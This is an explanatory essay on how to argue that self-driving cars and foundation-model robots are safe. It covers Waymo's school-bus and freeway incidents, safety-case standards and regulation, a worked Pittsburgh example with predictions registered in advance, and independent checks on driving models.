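Waymo replies to its critics that these events are few compared with the injuries its cars avoid. When the company announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but he accepted that they should behave better around school buses. Waymo reported no collisions from the original school-bus fault or the autumn freeway entries. Someone who cares mainly about injuries could reasonably prefer a fleet that sometimes passes a school bus illegally but rarely hits anyone.

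The Austin incident gives this argument some support. Five human drivers passed the same bus at about the same time, and none of them prompted a national investigation. According to Axios, Waymo believes its updated cars do better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo's safety board looked at rates of illegal passing by human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't give those rates.

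The argument is weaker for freeways. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, so a low injury rate there can't show that its freeway driving is safe. A lack of collisions is also weak evidence when there are so few events. If eleven entries into closed lanes end without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence, and even that bound is optimistic because some of the cars entered together. A Waymo car also struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January, and NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating the collision.

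Both sides would need failure rates to settle the matter. Incident reports don't contain them, because a car that waits properly for a school bus or steers around a closure doesn't generate a report. If 25 violations came from 250 encounters with stopped school buses, the cars would be dangerous near schools, but if they came from 250,000, the cars would probably be better than most drivers.

The reports also overrepresent mistakes that someone is in a position to see. The bus in the January incident had cameras to record vehicles that ignore its stop arms, and many workers and police officers are present at freeway closures. Nobody is watching when a car misreads a loose stop sign on a quiet street without consequences. Waymo's cars may therefore fail most often around school buses and construction zones, or their failures there may just be noticed more often.

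For the same reason, the lack of a similar list for another company is no evidence that its cars handle these scenes better. Over Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, even an uncommon mistake has had many chances to occur and be recorded. A fleet with two million miles may have encountered few closed freeway lanes, or none.

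## Putting the evidence together in a safety case

Crash rates reveal little about rare scenes, benchmarks contain only scenes that somebody chose, and a simulator can leave out an event that matters. A developer that relies on all three has to explain why, together, they justify letting a particular car drive without a human. It does this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms wrote safety cases long before self-driving companies did.

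"The car waits for stopped school buses" is a claim, and logs of 2,000 simulated buses, all handled correctly, are evidence. The argument is the reason for thinking the logs support the claim, and mistakes in it are easy to overlook. This argument assumes that simulated buses behave like real ones and that the software hasn't changed since the test. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in the argument. Waymo's August 2025 update, after which waiting cars sometimes moved out of a school bus's way, would have defeated this argument even if every log were genuine.

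### What the standards ask for

UL 4600, which the American safety organization UL first published in 2020, makes the safety case its central requirement for autonomous products. The developer has to address every topic on the standard's long lists, from sensor faults to maintenance, or justify leaving it out. An independent assessor reviews the case. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe any technology. Its lists help developers remember known kinds of problem, but they can't include a hazard that nobody has thought of.

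Clause 12 of ISO 21448 covers the decision to release the vehicle, which comes after the search for unknown scenarios. Reviewers check that the work from earlier clauses is complete and consistent, and that the residual risk meets the acceptance criteria. They can recommend release, release with conditions, or no release.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for the parts of a vehicle that use AI. The developer has to use evidence about the training data, the tests and the monitoring in service to argue that these parts meet their safety requirements. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025) finds that neither this standard nor related ones have specific provisions for foundation models. The researchers, all at NVIDIA, argue that conventional failure analysis suits parts that either work or don't, and whose failures have traceable causes. A foundation model's errors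 vary in degree, and engineers can't trace a badly planned path back to particular parameters.

### How Waymo and Aurora structure the argument

Waymo says it releases new driving software only after its safety framework has confirmed the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from ISO 26262's definition of safety. Waymo's paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favaro et al., 2023) divides hazards into three layers: the vehicle's hardware and software architecture, its driving behaviour, and how the service is run. The company sets acceptance criteria for these hazards and reviews each candidate release against them. After release, it uses what happens on the road to revise its risk estimates and the criteria.

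The framework also covers whether the safety case itself is credible. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro et al., 2026) describes how to score the support for each claim. An assessor judges separately whether the company has defined a sound procedure and whether it has carried it out. For example, a company might have an excellent written method for finding unknown hazards but have applied it to only one of its cities. The researchers call the scoring a starting point that is not conclusive on its own.

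Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, published its safety case framework in 2021. Its top claim is that the vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles are proficient in normal driving, fail safely, keep improving, withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and come from a trustworthy company. In 2025, Aurora announced that it had completed the safety case for its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston.

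Waymo and Aurora have published the structure of their safety arguments but not the full evidence. A claim about unfamiliar situations would fit most naturally under driving behaviour in Waymo's argument and under proficiency in Aurora's, but outsiders can't check how well the evidence supports it.

### Which regulators require one

| Rules | What they require | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
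| California | A safety case covering at least 14 areas, to obtain a permit | Adopted April 28, with some provisions phased in |
| UN Regulation 185 | A safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring in service, before approval of a vehicle type | Not in force; adoption due at the end of January 2027 unless enough countries object |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Much the same, without the approval procedure | Adopted in June; each country decides how to use it |
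| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| US federal rules | No compulsory safety case | Two bills advanced in House committees in 2026 |

The UN rules go furthest towards making the safety case an international norm. According to Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft of the global regulation defined a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The draft's requirements were general, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and it set no numerical limits. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month. The United Nations (2026) issued the treaty notice for Regulation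 185 on July 30. Countries have six months to object, and blocking the regulation would take objections from more than a fifth of them.

Regulators are still working out how to apply these rules to foundation models. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarizes two proposals. In October, Japan proposed that regulators consider special requirements for end-to-end systems, because it is hard to see how such a system reached a decision or to reproduce its mistakes. The Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its AI, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. This would save a lot of work, but a company audit can't show that a particular update left the car's behaviour around school buses unchanged.

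In 2022, the two Law Commissions whose work led to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act recommended that applicants submit a safety case. The Act sets the safety standard and leaves most of the detail to later regulations.

California's DMV evaluates the substance of each safety case and can call in outside experts. Its rules don't define "unreasonable risk", as Covington & Burling's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes, so the department has a lot of discretion. The department also may not see the whole argument, because applicants have to submit a "comprehensive description" of their safety case, according to Sidley Austin's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

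At the federal level, NHTSA has encouraged voluntary self-assessments for years, and companies have mostly submitted general descriptions. In February, a House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require safety cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The BUILD America 250 Act cleared a House committee 62 to 2 in May, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Its safety-case requirement covers heavy commercial vehicles but not most robotaxis, as Sidley Austin's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains.

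A compulsory safety case fits poorly with American vehicle law, which requires standards "stated in objective terms", as Sidley Austin's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* points out. NHTSA is planning something closer to a driving test. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants a list of required behaviours with tests that let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such tests could have caught the school-bus and construction-zone failures. But every published test describes a known scenario, so passing them all would be little evidence of safety in Area 3. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

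### A worked case: unknown hazards in Pittsburgh

Suppose a developer that runs driverless cars in several warm cities wants to start a service in Pittsburgh. The top claim in its safety case is that, with the current software release, the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable on the city's surface streets when there is no snow.

"Acceptable" needs a number. ISO 21448 permits several principles for choosing one, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, including that the new system be at least as good overall as what it replaces. In this invented example, human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles on the same streets. The developer sets itself a limit of 1.5 and reserves 0.3 of that for unknown hazards. The expected number from unknown hazards is

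injury crashes per million miles = u × [m × a + (1 − m) × b] + harm from false alarms

where

- u is the number of unfamiliar situations per million miles (100)
- m is the share of them that the car's monitor misses (16%)
- a is the chance that a missed one leads to an injury crash (1%)
- b is the chance that a detected one does, despite the fallback (0.1%).

The first term comes to 0.244, which leaves 0.056 for false alarms. If one needless stop in 100,000 injures someone, the car can make at most 5,600 such stops per million miles, or about one every 180 miles.

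The developer then needs four subclaims to justify these numbers.

| Subclaim | Supporting evidence | Main defeater | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving competence transfers to Pittsburgh | Predictions registered before entry and confirmed by supervised driving | The city has hazards the home cities lack | More dangerous errors or new hazard types than predicted |
| The car detects unfamiliar situations | Miss rate on scenes that the driving model mishandles | The monitor and the model share a blind spot | A miss rate clearly above 16% on those scenes |
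| The fallback is safe | Alarms triggered deliberately at random places and times | Stopping is dangerous in some places | A stretch of the route with no safe stop within reach, or harm above the limit for b |
| Monitoring finds new hazards in time | Planted faults, and a record of how soon staff find them | Mistakes that hurt nobody leave no trace | Police, schools or passengers report faults that the company had missed |

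An assessor who is 95% sure of each subclaim could be as little as 80% sure that all four are true. The formula also has a defeater, because an unknown hazard can occur in a scene that looks ordinary, as the school-bus fault did. The developer therefore has to define "unfamiliar" broadly enough to include any situation the car mishandles for a reason nobody had identified, even though this makes the monitor's task much harder.

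Dividing the claim into parts doesn't reduce the driving required if all the evidence comes from the road. The developer could directly support a limit of 0.3 injuries per million miles from unknown hazards by driving 10 million miles without one. To show that b, the share of detected situations that end in injury, is below 0.1%, it would need 3,000 detected situations without an injury. At 84 situations per million miles, that takes about 36 million miles. The division helps only because staged and simulated tests can produce these situations faster, and because engineers can see from a failed subclaim what to repair.

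#### Predictions registered before entering the city

The developer can test transfer most convincingly by freezing the software and filing its predictions with a regulator or another independent body before collecting any data in Pittsburgh. It then drives, say, 200,000 supervised miles there and compares the results with the predictions.

The developer can base some of its predictions on its existing logs. Suppose 60 types of hazard appear exactly once in the last 2 million miles from its home cities. Good–Turing estimation then predicts about six new types in the next 200,000 miles, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 11. If the cars encounter 25 new types over that distance in Pittsburgh, the home cities were a poor guide to Pittsburgh's hazards. The developer could also predict 40 dangerous errors, with a range of about 28 to 53, and count them by replaying each takeover in simulation.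 A count of 70 would refute the subclaim, even if the developer could explain each error well afterwards.

Pittsburgh also has a custom that would make a good test of broad knowledge. When a traffic light turns green, oncoming drivers often let the first car waiting to turn left go ahead of them. Because there are many written accounts of this "Pittsburgh left", a foundation model was probably trained on some of them, even if its developer has never recorded one on the road. The developer could predict that its car, when going straight, will yield smoothly in at least 95% of these encounters.

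A prediction is useful only if it could turn out wrong. A forecast of 0 to 500 errors is too wide to fail, so the independent body should check beforehand that a plausible bad result would fall outside the company's range. The body should also publish the results for every city the company registers, including any it abandons. Otherwise the company could register ten cities and report only the best three.

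#### Removing the foundation model

Confirmed predictions would show that the car drives well in Pittsburgh, but not why. If the developer attributes this performance to the foundation model's broad knowledge in the safety case, the developer has to test the system without that knowledge.

For example, the developer could replay 1,000 unfamiliar Pittsburgh scenes in closed-loop simulation. Suppose the complete system fails in 20 of them, a version retrained without the vision-language model fails in 60, and both fail in 15 of the same scenes. The model then prevents 45 failures and causes 5. This strongly supports the idea that the model's knowledge helps, though the five new failures may be the most valuable result of the test. The developer should also predict where the difference will appear. If the model's knowledge of local customs matters, the reduced version should do noticeably worse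 at Pittsburgh lefts but about as well at following the car ahead.

If both versions fail equally often, the explanation is wrong. The car might still be safe because of its lidar or its cautious speed, but the developer would have to rewrite the argument around those and collect evidence for them.

#### Detection, fallback and monitoring

The 16% in the formula is the rate at which the best monitor in Keser and colleagues' study missed real objects on the road. For Pittsburgh, the formula needs the rate at which the monitor misses scenes that this driving model mishandles. If the monitor misses half of those scenes, the first term rises from 0.244 to 0.55, nearly twice the whole allowance.

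Detection helps only if the car can then do something safe. Engineers can test this by triggering alarms while the car is in a tunnel, on a bridge or on the light-rail tracks that run along some Pittsburgh streets, and they should repeat the tests with the connection to remote staff cut. Emergency scenes are harder. In a July letter described by Holland & Knight (2026), NHTSA says that driverless cars have driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters, which it calls a functional insufficiency. A car that stops whenever it is unsure could make this problem worse.

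In monitoring, how fast the company responds matters as much as whether staff notice the fault. Suppose a hazard occurs once per million miles, and the company takes eight weeks after the first event to restrict or repair its cars. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would encounter the hazard about 16 more times before the fix, while one that drives 50,000 miles a week would probably not encounter it again. This is a good reason to start small in a new city, although a small fleet also takes longer to encounter the hazard for the first time.

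### Trusting the model or checking it

The Pittsburgh case relies on the foundation model to handle most unfamiliar situations and on the monitor and fallback to cover some of its mistakes. A developer could instead treat the model as untrusted. They would assume that it may propose a dangerous path at any time, and argue in the safety case that independent checks and a simple fallback will prevent harm.

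The best reason for trusting the model is that many rare situations require understanding what is happening in the scene. To recognize that a person holding a stop sign is directing traffic, or that a clear lane beside a burning car is a bad choice, a check would need much of the driving model's knowledge. A simpler check would either miss the model's mistakes in these situations or stop the car so often that stopping became a serious hazard. On this view, a developer should measure how well the model generalizes, because adding checks does not make that measurement unnecessary.

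The case for distrusting the model rests largely on arithmetic. Suppose the goal is that at most one dangerous path reaches the steering and brakes per 100 million miles. Showing this directly takes about 300 million miles without such a path. If the model proposes a dangerous path at most once per 100,000 miles, and a separate check misses at most one in 1,000 of these, together they meet the goal. Without making any claim about unfamiliar situations, the developer could support the first figure with 300,000 miles in which the model proposes no dangerous path, and the second by having the check stop 3,000 dangerous paths in a row. The developer could also retrain the model without losing all its evidence, because the check would stay the same.

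Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the check fails independently of the model. Suppose both use the same list of objects from the perception network. If the network leaves a pedestrian off the list, the model plans a path through the pedestrian, and the check finds nothing in the way. The check will miss every mistake of this kind, even if its code is flawless and a different team wrote it. If 10% of dangerous paths come from objects missing from the list, the check misses at least 10% of dangerous paths, and one gets through about every million miles, which is a hundred times worse than the goal.

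The 3,000 test paths might not reveal the problem, because testers usually produce dangerous paths by steering a simulated car towards something, which leaves the list of objects correct. To reveal it, they would also have to remove or misplace objects in the perception output, copying the kinds of errors the real network makes.

Waymo's validation layer may not be fully independent of the driving model it checks. In Waymo's published design the layer is separate, but the foundation model's decoder also produces "signals for trajectory validation", so at least some of the layer's input seems to come from that model. Waymo hasn't published how much the layer computes directly from raw lidar and radar readings.

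Pitale and colleagues propose a design with several safeguards. One estimates how unfamiliar the input is and how uncertain the model is, another rejects paths that break rules or physical limits, and a third chooses the path with the highest confidence among those that pass. They rate each possible failure by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. For example, compressing the model can make it detect obstacles that aren't there, a failure they rate at 9 × 7 × 4 = 252. The safeguards lower such ratings substantially, but the ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. Their fault tree also shows that, with the safeguards, two or more failures must occur together where one was enough before. This reduces the risk as much as it appears to only if the failures are independent, and an overconfident model could defeat both the uncertainty estimate and the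 choice between paths.

A more independent check would use its own sensors and conventional geometry. For example, a radar and lidar system could stop the car for any solid object in its path without identifying it. The developer could measure how much the check's failures still depend on the driving model's by collecting scenes in which the model fails and comparing the check's miss rate there with its miss rate in other scenes.

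For physical collisions, the argument that doesn't rely on the model is stronger, because engineers can build and test a separate collision check. That argument doesn't cover hand signals, closed lanes or fires, where the dangerous path may be physically clear. For those hazards, the developer has to keep the car out of the situation, have it ask a human, or present evidence that the model generalizes. A safety case that groups hazards by how each is handled would at least show how much of the risk depends on generalization.

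### Testing the assumptions after release

The Pittsburgh argument can become false after release even if nobody crashes. UL 4600 requires developers to use safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim no longer has the support the developer said it had, and the developer has to investigate.

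The rate of unfamiliar situations, assumed to be 100 per million miles, would make a good indicator. If that assumption is right, the developer should find about ten in the first 100,000 miles, and the chance of finding 20 or more is only about 0.3%. A count that high would therefore be a strong reason to doubt the assumption. Reaching a similar conclusion from injury crashes would take millions of miles. The developer has to count the situations in a random sample of drives as well as in the drives the monitor flagged, because a monitor that misses situations would make the total too low.

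A European Commission paper, also summarized on GlobalAutoRegs, tested more general indicators on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it would rate a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. Indicators like these should give early warning of ordinary collisions. They are less suited to detecting a car that passes a stopped school bus smoothly and with plenty of room, so a safety case also needs indicators for specific behaviour, such as the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass illegally.

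A threshold does little good if the company can raise it after a month of poor results. The safety case should state in advance what happens when an indicator crosses the threshold, for example that the cars stop using freeways until an independent reviewer accepts the fix.

### The danger of arguing for a conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is (confirmation bias). The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. It was only a few years old when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed that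 an aircraft with some 30 years of successful flying must be safe. A developer with hundreds of millions of driverless miles could easily make the same assumption about a hazard its cars have rarely met.

Leveson's remedy is to have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Other researchers have built this into the safety case. In eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, confidence in a claim grows as engineers identify reasons to doubt it and rule them out. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 also has developers search for such reasons, called defeaters, and record how they resolved each one. Later readers can then see which doubts the team considered, though a team can leave out doubts it doesn't know how to answer.

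People outside the team that wrote the safety case are more likely to raise awkward defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong. A company could pay a separate group to find defeaters and judge the group by how many serious ones it finds. Registered predictions also help, because nobody can adjust them to suit the results. Schnelle and colleagues' scoring could expose weakly supported claims, but if a company's own staff do the scoring, they may share the bias of those who wrote the case.

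If a company keeps its safety case private, the safety case may still improve the company's engineering, but regulators and the public have to take its conclusion on trust. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety complained that the draft SELF DRIVE Act didn't require companies to submit their safety cases routinely, according to Smart Cities Dive. California's review is better in this respect if the department or its experts examine the evidence as well as the description.

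### Robots in open settings

Developers now use foundation models to control robots in factories and hope to put these robots in homes, hospitals and shops. UL 4600 covers autonomous products in general, so a robot's safety case could have the same structure as a car's, but it would contain much less evidence. No robot company has a record comparable to Waymo's 271 million miles, and there is no equivalent of police crash records to show how often people injure somebody while doing the same household tasks.

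A humanoid robot that picks and packs car parts on a production line with 96% success would be impressive as a proof of concept. But if it handled one part a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. Most of those failures would probably be harmless, such as a dropped part, but the success rate doesn't distinguish them from the few that could hurt someone.

If the acceptance criterion is no more than one injury per million tasks, the developer would need 3 million tasks without an injury to support it at 95% confidence. One robot doing a task a minute around the clock would take nearly six years, while a hundred robots could do it in three weeks. Collecting enough evidence is therefore feasible for a factory that repeats one task. It is much harder for a home, where the tasks, rooms and people keep changing, and packing a million car parts provides almost no evidence about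 how safely a robot would respond to a toddler grabbing its leg.

Short simulated tests provide even less evidence about rare failures. If a language model controlled a simulated humanoid and succeeded in 61 of 100 independent episodes, its true success rate on those tasks would be between about 51% and 70%. Even if it succeeded in all 100, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%, or 30,000 failures per million tasks. Tests like this measure whether a model can do the job at all, which is reasonable at this stage, but they don't measure how often it would injure someone.

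A robot developer has no mileage or human benchmark to rely on, so it has more reason than a car company to treat the model as untrusted. It can limit the robot's speed, strength and weight so that few mistakes could cause serious injury, whatever the model does. A slow robot arm on a fixed base can usually stop safely, but a walking humanoid may fall on someone if its motors lose power.
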